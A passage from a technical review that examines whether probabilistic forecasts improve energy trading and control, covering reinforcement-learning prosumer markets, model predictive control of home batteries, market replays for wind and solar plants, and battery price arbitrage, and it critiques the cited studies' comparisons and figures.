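The learning agent can't distinguish the two kinds of day, but it learns to sell somewhat less than the forecast. This gains it 5.4 of the 9.6 euros that using the distribution is worth. To gain the rest, it would need an input that identifies the kind of day. These gains assume that the agent's reward is the money it earns and that the forecast errors in training resemble those it meets later.

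### Ten simulated Finnish prosumers

In *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Transformers for Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading*, Shah, Barrett and Mason (2025) gave DQN agents a probabilistic forecast. They simulated a community of four dairy farms and six households in rural Finland, all with solar panels and batteries. Two of the households also had electric cars.

The forecasts come from a transformer, a neural network that learns which earlier hours matter most for a prediction. For each prosumer's load and solar output three hours ahead, it gives a mean μ and a variance σ². During training, each outcome y adds the following to the model's loss, which training tries to minimise:

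½ × (log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²)

The second term penalises large errors, especially when the predicted variance is small. The first penalises large variances, so the model can't reduce its loss by always predicting a huge one. If the forecast typically misses by 2 kWh, the average loss is 1.19 with the correct variance of 4. It rises to 2.00 if the predicted variance is too low, at 1, and to 1.51 if it is too high, at 16. Two further terms penalise abrupt jumps between consecutive forecasts and any forecast of solar output at night.

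This loss treats every forecast as a normal distribution, which is symmetric around its mean. It can't represent a morning when fog will probably lift but may stay all day, because the risk is then mostly on one side.

Each agent's state contains seven numbers: current load, generation and battery level, the two forecasts, and the uncertainty of each forecast. The agent chooses among eight actions, such as buying electricity to charge the battery or discharging it to sell. Shah and colleagues set the rewards by hand, in points, and some rewards rise with a confidence score. The table shows four of the reward rules, assuming the score runs from 0 to 1.

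| Action | Points at zero confidence | Points at full confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buy energy for the battery off-peak, when the forecast shows a deficit at the peak | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Store surplus solar energy in the same off-peak period | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Discharge the battery at the peak to help cover the load | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Use only the panels' output at the peak, when it almost equals the load | 1.2 | 1.2 |

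Every hour, the agents report their surplus or deficit to an auctioneer, who sets prices from the ratio of local supply to demand, as in the neighbourhood markets above. The auction matches buyers with sellers, and the grid absorbs any remaining surplus or supplies any remaining deficit. Shah and colleagues trained the agents over two million time steps and averaged the results of ten test runs.

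| Result | Trading between prosumers | Fixed rules | DQN without forecasts | DQN with forecasts and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of electricity bought | No | 125,400 euros | 105,000 euros | 99,100 euros |
| Cost of electricity bought | Yes | 119,500 euros | 102,100 euros | 96,800 euros |
| Revenue from sales | No | 3,600 euros | 7,850 euros | 8,350 euros |
| Revenue from sales | Yes | 4,400 euros | 14,450 euros | 20,900 euros |

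With peer trading, the forecasts cut the purchase cost by 5,300 euros and raised sales revenue by 6,450 euros. Shah and colleagues give the cost saving as 3.2%, but their amounts imply 5.2%. They report that peak-hour demand from the grid fell by 45.6%, from 21,850 to 11,900 kilowatts. These figures are too large for ten prosumers at any one moment, so they must be totals over many hours.

When one member sells to another, the seller's revenue is the buyer's cost, so the community's cost is best measured as purchases minus sales. The forecasts reduced that cost from 87,650 to 75,900 euros, or 13%. Replacing the fixed rules with a DQN without forecasts had already saved more than twice as much.

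### Where the Finnish gain could have come from

One DQN agent has forecasts with uncertainty and the other has no forecasts. The paper describes no agent that received only the means, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the uncertainty. A point forecast three hours ahead would be enough to let an agent charge before an evening peak, which could explain much of the fall in peak demand.

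The rewards make this more likely. When load exceeds generation off-peak, charging from the grid normally earns 0.5 points, but a forecast deficit at the peak raises this to at least 1.5, however uncertain the forecast is. No other action available in that case earns more than 1 point immediately. Confidence changes which action earns the most immediate points mainly when load and generation almost balance. At the peak, for example, discharging earns more than using only the panels' output if confidence is above 0.6. Confidence could also affect choices through the points an agent expects later, but the results don't isolate this effect.

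The confidence bonus may also discourage charging when the household should charge more. At the prices in the Estonian example, a household should store enough to meet its needs with 75% probability. If it expects to need 4 kWh, it should store 4.3 kWh when the standard deviation is 0.5 kWh and 5.3 kWh when the standard deviation is 2 kWh. However, the agent earns fewer points for charging when the forecast is more uncertain.

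An agent also gets the same number of points for selling 1 kWh as for selling 5, and the rules above don't depend on the exact price, so the points don't measure profit. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) instead describes a reward equal to the profit or loss from trading and settlement. Because the Finnish rewards use forecasts and confidence, the agent without forecasts was presumably also trained on different rewards, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

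Forecast errors also cost unusually little in this market. The agents trade their current surplus or deficit, so they never promise energy they then fail to deliver and pay no imbalance charge. An error can still leave the battery too full or too empty, but the losses that Kostmann and Härdle found in their German simulation cannot occur.

The forecast variance is useful only if it is roughly right. Shah and colleagues name three measures of their forecasts' quality, including the continuous ranked probability score, but give no values. These values matter because calibration can affect earnings. In an experiment in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018), an agent ordering perishable goods for four shops, much like the newspaper seller, earned more when it planned with recalibrated sales forecasts. An agent given a badly calibrated variance could learn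 to ignore it or learn a strategy that fails when the weather changes.

The Finnish results are therefore good evidence that learning agents benefit from this combination of forecasts and rewards, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from stating the uncertainty.

### A planner that trusted its forecast

Making a forecast worse is another way to test whether software relies on it too heavily. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand, with solar panels, a battery, an electric car and a heat pump. The house was supposed to stay between 20 and 24 °C when occupied, and the car's battery had to be 80% full at departure.

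Yuan and colleagues compared learned controllers with a planner that used model predictive control, which calculates the best schedule for the coming hours, carries out only the first step, then plans again from the new situation. All the controllers received point forecasts, and the planner treated them as exact. The researchers then added errors of about 1.3 °C to the temperature forecasts, 18% to the solar output forecasts and 9% to the price forecasts. Part of each error lasted all day, and the rest carried over from hour to hour, as errors in real weather forecasts do.

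The planner left the house outside the comfort range for 103 hours in the year with perfect forecasts and 1,443 hours with degraded ones, while its cost changed by no more than 10 New Zealand dollars. The learned controllers' results barely changed with the degraded forecasts.

In the hours when the planner let the house leave the temperature range, the house was outside it by an average of only about 0.15 °C, based on the reported daily totals. The cheapest plan probably let the temperature drift to the edge of the range, where any small error would push it outside. In the study's model of the house, staying 0.2 °C warmer takes about 10 watts of extra heat-pump power, so a small safety margin might have prevented many of the violations at little cost.

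Such margins are a common remedy, but *Battery-Swapping Station Operation Under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on batteries, that a fixed reserve achieves robustness by leaving some capacity unused.

The learned controllers were steadier for two reasons. They used the forecast as one input among several, and the best of them had a guard that checked the measured temperature every hour and overrode the heat pump if the next hour would be too cold or too warm. With perfect forecasts, removing this guard raised comfort violations from 104 to 877 hours. The planner had no such guard, so its failure does not show that learning is better than planning.

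The simplest learned controller, which had no guard, averaged 3,325 hours outside the comfort range, more than twice as many as the planner with degraded forecasts. Its result ranged from 333 to 5,448 hours across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Shah and colleagues' table gives only averages, so it doesn't show how much of the Finnish gain might come from chance variation between training runs.

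An earlier storage study, *Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy* (2022), also found that forecast errors did not significantly affect a learned agent. These experiments show that controllers can be robust to forecast errors without a probabilistic forecast, but because none of the controllers received one, the experiments do not measure how much it would have improved their results.

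### A warning in words

A forecast can also include a sentence about its uncertainty. In *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) tested whether language models would use such a warning. The models controlled the cooling of a simulated office building in Tokyo, where a heat pump could fill a tank with cold water for later. Each working hour, they chose one of four output levels for the heat pump, aiming to keep carbon emissions low without leaving the building short of cooling.

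Shioda and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a language model that anyone can download, on 30 example situations. The training rewarded each action according to its value in an optimal plan calculated with future demand known. In a three-day test with accurate forecasts, the training cut emissions under the model's control from 70.5 to 61.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide, close to the optimum of 60.8. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, reached 60.9 without special training.

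The next test used demand forecasts that were 5 to 12% too low. The language models received a warning that the forecast might be wrong, along with running statistics of its past errors. A planner using model predictive control received only the forecast, and was the only controller to leave demand unmet. GPT-5 used the warning on the third morning, when the tank was nearly empty. It ran the heat pump at a medium level in case demand exceeded the forecast, and left heavier charging for later hours with cleaner electricity.

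The fine-tuned model treated the forecast as exact in its written reasoning, despite the warning. It still met all the demand, but Shioda and colleagues do not count this as robustness because they tested only one pattern of errors. They attribute the model's treatment of the forecast to its training, in which the future was always known and caution was therefore never rewarded. They suggest scoring each action against many possible demand paths instead.

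The same problem could affect a trading agent. If the simulator's forecasts are perfect during training, the agent has no errors to learn from, and adding a variance to its state later will not teach it how to use it.

The test was also easier than trading under real uncertainty because the forecast was always too low. GPT-5 detected this bias and adjusted for it, but a planner could have removed most of the error with a simple correction. If the forecast is 44 kilowatts and past forecasts were 12% below actual demand, the best estimate is 44/0.88, or 50 kilowatts. This correction would not have helped with errors that are as often too high as too low.

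### Forecasts for a hydroelectric store

Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet (2026), in *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to separating the effects of different inputs. Their agent controlled a small pumped-hydro plant, which pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it through a turbine when the price is high. They varied only the information in the agent's state and kept the agent, rewards and training method the same.

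One group of the agent's inputs described the current price and the time, and another compared the price with recent prices. A third contained price forecasts for the next 24 hours, a comparison of the current price with those forecasts, and a measure of how much five forecasting models disagreed. Klicks and colleagues trained the agent on Belgian prices from 2007 to 2009, selected the best version using prices from 2010 and 2011, and tested it on prices from 2012 to 2025. They also tested it in 39 other European price zones.

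| Information in the state | Share of the optimal profit, Belgium 2012–2025 | Median share in other zones |
|---|---|---|
| Current price and time | 28.8% | 5.7% |
| Forecasts only | 33.4% | 26.8% |
| Current price, time and forecasts | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| Current price, time and recent comparison | 49.9% | 39.8% |
| All three groups | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| Simple rule based on recent prices, no learning | 37.4% | 29.2% |

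Forecasts alone did worse than a simple rule that bought when the price was low compared with recent prices and sold when it was high. They were much more useful when combined with other information. Adding them to the other two groups of information raised the Belgian result from 49.9% to 55.6%.

Klicks and colleagues always added or removed the forecasts and the disagreement measure together, so their results don't show whether the disagreement measure contributed to the improvement. Disagreement is also an incomplete measure of uncertainty, because five models trained on the same data can agree closely and all be wrong, especially when the market changes. The forecasts' average error rose from 5.58 euros per MWh in the selection period to 15.22 in the test period, which included the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022.

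Because Klicks and colleagues have published their code, anyone could retrain the agent without the disagreement measure and compare the results. This would be an easy first test, though it would still involve price forecasts and storage rather than commitments to deliver solar energy.

### Errors that are too well behaved

Many multi-agent trading studies cannot show the value of a probabilistic forecast because their forecast errors are too simple. In *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025), for example, households receive forecasts of their own load and solar output one step ahead. The simulator creates each forecast by multiplying the true value by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

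This is a small error for a single home, given that the best method in Kostmann and Härdle's test of German households had a median error of 17%. The noise is also independent from hour to hour, as in the shared-battery simulations, and from home to home, so most of it cancels out. Over a day of 24 similar hours, the error would be only about 1% of one household's total and about 0.3% of the combined total for ten similar households.

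If the standard deviation of the error is always about 5% of the forecast, an agent can calculate the uncertainty from the point forecast alone. A forecast of 2 kWh always has a standard deviation of about 0.1 kWh, so a separate column of variances would add almost no information. For an agent to benefit from uncertainty estimates, the simulation must include both calm and unsettled days with the same mean forecast.

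Other studies leave out forecast uncertainty. In *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Expert Workflow* (Lou, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the agents observe their current load and available generation but no forecast. *Combating Uncertainties in Wind and Distributed PV Energy Sources* (Ghasemi, Shojaeighadikolaei and Hashemi, 2023) uses a trained model to give a learning agent point forecasts of wind power. It also describes an earlier battery study that represented price uncertainty as a range of plus or minus 5%.

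These are reasonable simplifications in research on fairness, voltage limits or pricing. But a good result under such conditions is weak evidence of how well an agent would perform with a real forecast for a single home.

### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, an experiment would train the same agent several times, changing only what it knows about the future.

| What the agent receives | What it adds to the row above |
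|---|---|
| No forecast | (starting point) |
| The mean forecast | The value of having a forecast |
| The mean, with variances shuffled between periods | The effect of extra inputs that carry no information |
| The mean, with the correct variances | The value of knowing how uncertain each period is |
| The actual outcome | The value of perfect information |

The shuffled variances matter because extra inputs can affect training even when they are useless. *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (2022) points out that longer forecasts give a controller more information but also make it harder to train. If the agent earned the same profit with shuffled variances as with correct ones, it would not be using the uncertainty.

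Every version would need the same reward, measured in euros and including a charge for energy promised but not delivered. The forecast errors should come from a real forecasting model with published calibration results, and each version should be trained from many random starting points. Adding a planner that treats the mean forecast as certain would show how much caution the agents learn from experience alone.

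No one appears to have published this experiment for learning agents in a local energy market, but researchers have made a similar comparison for planners that control home batteries.

### Planners with and without the distribution

In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control based on Mixed Random Variables*, Pinter, Beichter and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 German homes from mid-July to mid-December, using measured consumption and solar output. For each of the next 24 hours, a forecasting model predicted 99 quantiles of each home's consumption minus its solar output. One planner received the whole distribution, and another received only its mean.

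A planner also needs a rule for when the forecast is wrong. Either the battery follows its schedule and the grid absorbs the error, or the battery absorbs as much of the error as it can to keep the exchange with the grid on schedule. Pinter and colleagues tested both rules, and the table shows the average electricity cost per home over the five months.

| What absorbs the error | Plan based on the mean | Plan based on the distribution |
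|---|---|---|
| The grid | 487 euros | 452 euros |
| The battery, as far as possible | 431 euros | 411 euros |

With perfect forecasts, the cost would have been 388 euros, so uncertainty cost the mean-based planner 43 euros when the battery absorbed the errors. Using the distribution recovered 47% of that. The mean-based planner tended to empty the battery early in the night and then had to buy expensive electricity. The planner that used the distribution kept some energy in the battery in case demand was higher than expected.

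The rule for handling forecast errors mattered more than using a forecast distribution. Letting the battery absorb the errors saved 56 euros even with a point forecast. With a simple controller that used no forecast, storing surplus solar energy and using it when needed, the cost was 448 euros. This was lower than for both planners that kept to a fixed battery schedule, including the one that used the distribution.

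In the best version, the planner also decided in advance how far the battery could depart from its schedule, so some of the 20-euro saving may come from this extra flexibility. The forecasts used only past consumption and solar output, not weather forecasts, and better forecasts would leave less uncertainty for the planner to manage.

Sacilotto, Bernardelli and Gualandi (2026), in *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems*, found a much smaller benefit. They combined measured consumption of Swiss households with solar and price data from Italy. They compared a planner that used the average of 100 scenarios with one that used all 100, measuring how much of the possible improvement over the simple storage rule each achieved across 318 days.

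For houses, the planner that used the average achieved 69% of the possible cost saving, and the one that used all the scenarios achieved 71%. For apartments, the figures were 66% and 69%. The possible saving was only about 40 euros, so using all the scenarios saved roughly one euro more per household. It took about 260 times as much computing time, but still only ten seconds per simulated day.

When the aim was to reduce emissions, calculated from the grid's average carbon intensity, both planners did worse than the simple rule in seven of eight cases. The rule was already close to the best possible result, so planning could reduce emissions only slightly further, and the planners' forecast errors added more emissions than that.

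Several differences could explain why the distribution was worth so much less here than in Germany. The Italian planners measured current consumption and solar output before each decision and planned again every 15 minutes, so they could correct errors quickly. When Sacilotto and colleagues removed that measurement, the planner with all the scenarios did worse than the simple rule. Knowing current consumption and solar output lowered a household's costs far more than knowing the distribution for the next day.

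Errors also cost less. In the German simulation, electricity cost an average of 40 cents per kilowatt-hour to buy and earned 8 when sold. Under the Italian tariff, a household buys at about 21 cents and sells at 10 when the wholesale price is 10 cents. The gap is a third as wide, so buying back energy sold too early costs much less. The scenario planner may also have underestimated the value of caution, because its calculations assumed that the true scenario would be known after the first 15 minutes.

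Results elsewhere vary just as widely. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that planning for uncertainty cut a charging station's costs by only 0.8% over 280 days, and concludes that the point forecast was acceptable in that case. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a review, describes a 13% saving in an isolated microgrid, a small local network with no connection to the main grid. Such a network can't buy power from the grid when it runs short, so mistakes are likely to be expensive.

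A learning agent would probably gain less from the forecast distribution than a planner in the same home, because it would already have learned some caution from its mistakes. Both would gain more in a local market that charges households for missing their commitments than in one where households can trade freely with the grid at similar buying and selling prices.

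## Replays of past markets

In a replay of a past market, researchers use recorded prices, a plant's output and the forecasts available before each auction to calculate what different trading strategies would have earned.

Suppose the solar plant's owner could have sold either the point forecast of 10 MWh or a cautious 7.2 MWh, under dual pricing with a day-ahead price of 60 euros per MWh, a surplus price of 40 and a shortfall price of 110. On a day when the plant produced 8 MWh, the cautious bid would have earned 464 euros, compared with 380 for the point forecast. On a day when the plant produced 12 MWh, the cautious bid would have earned 624 euros, compared with 680. A single day is weak evidence for either bid, so a replay adds up the results over months or years.

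### What a replay leaves out

Most replays assume that the trader would not have changed any price. They can therefore show what a small trader would have gained by being the first to use a strategy, but not what traders would gain if they all used it.

Many replays also change the forecast and the strategy together. If quantile bids based on a new model earn more than point bids based on an old one, the gain may come from better weather data rather than from using the distribution. A fairer test is to compare bidding the mean of one probabilistic forecast with bidding the best quantile of the same forecast.

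The trader in a replay may also have information that nobody had at the time, such as the next day's imbalance prices. Researchers introduce hindsight less obviously when they choose a setting, such as a risk limit, because it earned the most over the test period. The result is always the trader's revenue, which may include transfers from other market participants.

### Wind farms and known prices

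Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis ran an early replay in 2007, for a wind farm in the Dutch market over one year. Bids based on the forecast distribution earned more than bids based on the point forecast. The test dates from a period when an error in either direction usually cost the seller money.

Alessandrini and colleagues made the fairer comparison for an 8-megawatt wind farm in the mountains of southern Italy. For each hour, they found the 20 past weather forecasts most similar to the current one and treated the farm's actual output each time as a possible outcome. One strategy was to sell the mean of the 20 outcomes, and the other was to sell the optimal quantile. Both used the same forecast, made 36 to 59 hours ahead.

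Selling the quantile raised annual income by 23% when the owner knew the day-ahead and imbalance prices in advance. In a more realistic version, the owner predicted each price as the average for the same hour over the previous seven days. Selling the quantile still earned more than selling the mean, but by considerably less. Alessandrini and colleagues show this smaller gain only as a line on a chart of cumulative income.

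Knowing prices can be worth more than having a good output forecast. In the earlier example, extra energy earns only 20 euros half the time and missing energy costs 160 the other half, while deviations that help the system settle at the day-ahead price of 60. Output is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 MWh.

| What the owner knows | Quantity sold | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output | 5 MWh | 212.5 euros |
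| Distribution of output and average imbalance prices | 2.86 MWh | 228.6 euros |
| Actual imbalance prices, but nothing about the day's output | 0 or 10 MWh | 300 euros |

Using the distribution raises revenue by 8%, while knowing the prices without any output forecast raises it by 41%. The Italian gain of 23% probably combines the two effects, so it is an upper limit on the gain from using the distribution alone.

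The test period is also unclear. The paper describes 2011 as the training year and 2012 as the forecast year, but the farm's power data end in May 2012 and the income chart is labeled 2011.

### A solar plant in three markets

Visser, AlSkaif and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic solar power forecasting*, replayed the Dutch market of 2020 for a 1-megawatt solar plant. They calculated its output from weather measurements at Cabauw, in the centre of the country, and trained the forecasting models on data from the previous two years.

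The plant's owner first sold a quantity in the day-ahead auction, then corrected it once in the intraday market using a newer forecast, and finally settled the remaining error at the recorded imbalance price. With a point forecast, the owner sold the forecast quantity, or nothing if the price was negative. With a probabilistic forecast, the owner chose the quantity with the highest average revenue over 100 scenarios.

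The table shows the revenue for the year. The score is the continuous ranked probability score of the day-ahead forecast, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score | Revenue from day-ahead sale only | Revenue with a correction 15 minutes before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point: extends the latest output | 11.1 | 17,083 euros | 26,910 euros |
| Point: physical model of the panels | 9.5 | 20,596 euros | 22,786 euros |
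| Point: linear regression | 8.2 | 19,978 euros | 25,852 euros |
| Point: random forest | 7.0 | 19,723 euros | 25,820 euros |
| Probabilistic: the last 21 recordings | 7.9 | 18,370 euros | 18,321 euros |
| Probabilistic: quantile regression | 6.1 | 21,723 euros | 26,967 euros |
| Probabilistic: quantile regression forest | 4.8 | 22,047 euros | 26,712 euros |
| Exact output known in advance | 0 | 27,080 euros | 27,080 euros |

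The two forests are the best test of using the distribution. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. A quantile regression forest keeps the whole distribution of past outcomes in its trees instead of only their mean. With day-ahead sales only, using the distribution was worth 2,324 euros, or 12%.

| Source of revenue | Random forest | Quantile regression forest |
|---|---|---|
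| Day-ahead sales | 27,712 euros | 25,717 euros |
| Payment for surplus | 1,783 euros | 3,147 euros |
| Charge for shortfall | −9,772 euros | −6,817 euros |
| Total | 19,723 euros | 22,047 euros |

With the random forest, the owner earned 7,357 euros less than an owner who sold the exact output. Using the distribution from the quantile regression forest recovered almost a third of that. The owner sold less in advance, but smaller shortfall charges and more income from surpluses more than made up for the lost sales.

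Some of this gain may come from hindsight. The strategy needed assumed penalties for surplus and shortfall, and Visser and colleagues used the pair that gave the highest revenue. They don't say they chose it using data from a separate period.

Probabilistic forecasts did not always earn more than point forecasts. The one based on the last 21 recordings earned less than three of the four point forecasts because it used no information about the next day's weather.

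### What intraday trading added

The best day-ahead revenue was 22,047 euros. A correction 15 minutes before delivery raised the best revenue by 22%, to 26,967 euros, and cut the smallest total imbalance by almost half, from 370 to 197 MWh. Most of the revenue gain came from trading late. The best revenue was 23,576 euros with a correction three hours before delivery and 25,760 euros with a correction one hour before.

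A sophisticated model was hardly necessary at such short notice. The forecast that extended the plant's latest output was the worst for the day-ahead auction, but it earned the most with a correction one hour ahead and came within 57 euros of the best result at 15 minutes. The distribution also became less valuable because less uncertainty remained, and the gap between the two forests shrank from 2,324 to 892 euros.

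The replay probably overstates the gain from intraday trading. Intraday prices were not public, so Visser and colleagues assumed that they equaled day-ahead prices. The owner could therefore correct forecast errors at no extra cost, paying only for the imbalance left at the end. In a real market, a cloud bank that covers one solar plant covers many others, and their owners all try to buy at once, which raises the price. Visser and colleagues expect their assumption to have a negligible effect on the results because it would affect all models similarly. That may hold for the ranking of the models, but not for the gain from intraday trading.

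They also assumed that the owner knew the day-ahead price when bidding. This matters less for a plant without a battery, because its owner mainly needs to know when the price will be negative, and in a real auction could refuse to sell below zero.

### Linking the hours

The 100 scenarios came from a method that Pinson and colleagues had developed for wind. A set of quantiles describes each hour separately, without showing whether a cloudy noon is likely to come with a cloudy one o'clock. The method learns this from past forecast errors:

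1. For each past hour, find where the actual output fell in the forecast distribution. An output equal to the 10% quantile gives 0.10.
2. Convert that number to the matching point on a standard normal distribution. For 0.10, this is −1.28.
3. Measure how strongly these values are correlated between hours. Visser and colleagues used the last 30 days, so that the result would follow the seasons.
4. Draw random sets of normal values with the same correlations.
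5. Convert each value back to a probability, and read off that quantile from the new forecast.

On the foggy day, a draw of −1.28 for noon gives the 10% quantile, or 4 MWh. If noon and one o'clock have a correlation of 0.9, the value for one o'clock then averages −1.15, about the 12% quantile, so the fog usually lasts through both hours. With independent draws, half of the scenarios with a foggy noon would have above-median output an hour later.

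The method works only if the original forecasts are well calibrated. If output falls below the 10% quantile a quarter of the time, the values in the second step no longer follow a standard normal distribution.

Linking the hours made no difference to this solar plant's best bid, since the revenue in each hour depended only on that hour's output. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles would have worked equally well. The links matter when a plant has a battery, because energy stored at noon leaves less room in it at one o'clock.

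### A Swedish park with wind, solar and storage

*Quantifying the value of probabilistic forecasts when trading renewable hybrid power parks* (Lindberg, Zhu and Widén, 2024) uses almost two years of data from an operating park in Sweden that combines wind turbines, solar panels and a battery. It compares point forecasts with two probabilistic models, one simple and one advanced, for trading in the day-ahead market.

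For this park, the simple probabilistic model earned a higher unit profit than any of the point forecasts, although it was less accurate. Refining the uncertainty estimate with the advanced model brought no significant improvement.

The earlier newsvendor example shows how this can happen. The best bid there was 2.86 MWh, and selling the mean of 5 MWh cost 16.1 euros more. If a crude distribution leads the owner to sell 3.5 MWh, that bid costs only 1.4 euros more than the best one. The crude distribution therefore captures 91% of the gain that a perfect one would bring.

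The probabilistic model also reduced the energy passing through the battery by 61 to 87%. A park that bids its point forecast may have to use the battery to correct many of its errors, while a park that allows for uncertainty in its bid can save the battery for the expensive ones. If battery life depended only on the energy passing through, the battery would last 2.6 to 7.7 times as long. Real batteries also age while idle, so the benefit would be smaller.

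An idle battery may mean missed profitable trades, so low battery use is not a benefit in itself. Lindberg and colleagues found that a point forecast was preferable with 0.6 MWh of storage per megawatt of wind and solar capacity. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt park would have a 60 MWh battery, which could cover a 20-megawatt shortfall for three hours. The battery can correct many errors after they occur, so there is less to gain from a cautious bid. Pinter and colleagues' results for German homes fit this explanation, since letting the battery absorb errors saved more than planning with the distribution.

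The probabilistic models were worth more when the park had a larger grid connection. With a small connection, part of the uncertainty about production doesn't affect exports. A park that can export only 60 megawatts sends the same amount to the grid whether it could have produced 70 or 90. The probabilistic approach also raised unit profit when the regulating price, which operators pay for balancing energy, was harder to forecast than the day-ahead price.

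These results come from one park, so 0.6 MWh per megawatt is not a general threshold. A different market or a more expensive battery could change it.

In *Impact of Renewable Power and Market Price Forecasts*, Zhu, Lindberg and colleagues simulated a plant with storage and separately varied the errors in its wind and day-ahead price forecasts. The wind errors reduced profit more. The plant has to pay for the imbalance when its wind forecast is wrong, whereas a wrong price forecast can make the battery sell at the wrong hour, but the plant still delivers what it sold.

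### Batteries that trade on price forecasts

The owner of a battery without its own panels or turbines needs to forecast prices rather than output, because the battery earns money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. If the owner cares only about average profit, the expected price in each hour is enough. Hirsch and Ziel (2026) note in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* that such an owner gains nothing from a probabilistic forecast.

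A probabilistic forecast becomes useful when a battery owner wants to avoid days with a high risk of loss. *From electricity prices to profits* (Weron and Maciejowska, 2026) tested this with a 1 MWh battery in the German and Spanish day-ahead markets from 2022 to 2024. Each day, the trading strategy could buy electricity in one hour and sell it in a later one. With the point forecast, it used the pair of hours with the highest expected profit. With a probabilistic forecast, it used the pair with the highest median profit but did not trade if the probability of a loss exceeded a set limit.

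The table shows each strategy's profit as a share of what the battery would have earned with perfect foresight. The trading cost of 40 euros per MWh corresponds to average German grid fees for energy-intensive industry.

| Strategy | Germany, no cost | Germany, 40 euros | Spain, no cost | Spain, 40 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast, trades every day | 90.4% | 80.4% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
| Point forecast, trades if it expects a profit | 90.4% | 83.0% | 87.6% | 61.4% |
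| Same forecasting model, with a distribution from its past errors | 90.0% | 83.8% | 86.6% | 64.1% |
| Best new method, which also averages several forecasts | 90.9% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 67.0% |

Without trading costs, the probabilistic forecasts made little difference, because the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices almost always made up for the energy lost in the battery. At a trading cost of 40 euros, trading was unprofitable on 20% of days in Germany and 43% in Spain even with perfect foresight, so knowing when not to trade became valuable.

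Most of that value was available without a probabilistic forecast. In Spain, refusing to trade when the point forecast predicted a loss raised the result by 21 percentage points, and the best probabilistic method added less than 6. The 2.5 to 5.5% improvement over the point forecast that Weron and Maciejowska report is measured in percentage points of the perfect-foresight profit. Relative to the profit from trading on the point forecast, the gain was 3% in Germany and 9% in Spain, or roughly 500 euros a year for a 1 MWh battery.

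The new method also changed the forecast by averaging models trained on different lengths of history. Adding a distribution to the original model produced only about a third of the German gain and half of the Spanish one. Even these smaller gains are somewhat inflated, because the table uses the risk limit that turned out most profitable over the three years.

The increase in average profit under the limit is also surprising. Suppose a trade has a 55% chance of losing 10 euros and a 45% chance of earning 20. Its average profit is 3.50 euros, so an owner seeking the highest average should accept it, but a limit of 50% would rule it out. One likely explanation is that the battery was used to trade the pair of hours that looked best out of 276. The forecast often overestimates the profit of the best-looking pair, and a stricter rule helps correct for this. A point forecast with a fixed safety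 margin might have achieved some of the same gain, but Weron and Maciejowska did not test one.

The clearest benefit was lower risk. In Germany, the loss that the battery exceeded on only 5% of its trading days fell from 21.77 euros to 13.82. In Spain, it fell from 27.88 euros to 21.42.

### Why hourly distributions are not enough

A battery's profit depends on the difference between two prices, and prices in different hours tend to move together. An unexpectedly windless day raises both the price at which the battery buys and the price at which it sells. For two prices with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ,

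variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂

Suppose both prices have a standard deviation of 20 euros, and the profit is normally distributed with an expected value of 10 euros. If the prices were independent, the standard deviation of the profit would be 28.3 euros and the chance of a loss 36%. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 12.6 euros and the chance of a loss is 21%. An owner who accepts at most a 30% chance of a loss would wrongly refuse the trade if they treated the prices as independent.

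One method that Weron and Maciejowska tested made this assumption. Its 95% ranges were slightly too narrow for hourly prices but too wide for battery profit, containing 96.4 to 98.4% of outcomes. The version that averaged forecasts had the best overall score of any method for German hourly prices, but with trading costs included, it earned 81.0% of the perfect-foresight profit in Germany, less than the point forecast did.

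Ignoring the correlation can also make a trade look too safe. A battery that needs four hours to discharge might sell equal amounts in four evening hours. If each price has a standard deviation of 20 euros and the prices are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 10 euros. If the correlation between each pair of prices is 0.9, it is 19.2 euros. Prices can be correlated this way because a mild evening lowers all four.

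Hirsch and Ziel isolated this effect by comparing versions of one model that had identical hourly distributions and differed only in how they linked the hours. They used German day-ahead prices from the end of 2018 to 2023 and a battery scheduled to maximise average profit in the worst 10% of forecast outcomes. Each version also predicted a level that daily profit should fall below on 10% of days. For a four-hour battery with one cycle a day, profit fell below that level on about 25% of days when the model treated the hours as independent and on about 17% when it used their past correlations, so linking the hours removed roughly half of the excess over the expected 10%.

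### When a worse forecast earns more

Researchers often judge which probabilistic forecast is best by the profit a battery earns trading on it. Hirsch and Ziel list seven studies that did this with the same kind of strategy. The trader uses the median forecast to choose a cheap hour to buy and an expensive hour to sell. The buy order's price limit is an upper quantile of the cheap hour's forecast, and the sell order's limit is a lower quantile of the expensive hour's forecast. In the simplest version, the trade happens only if both orders succeed.

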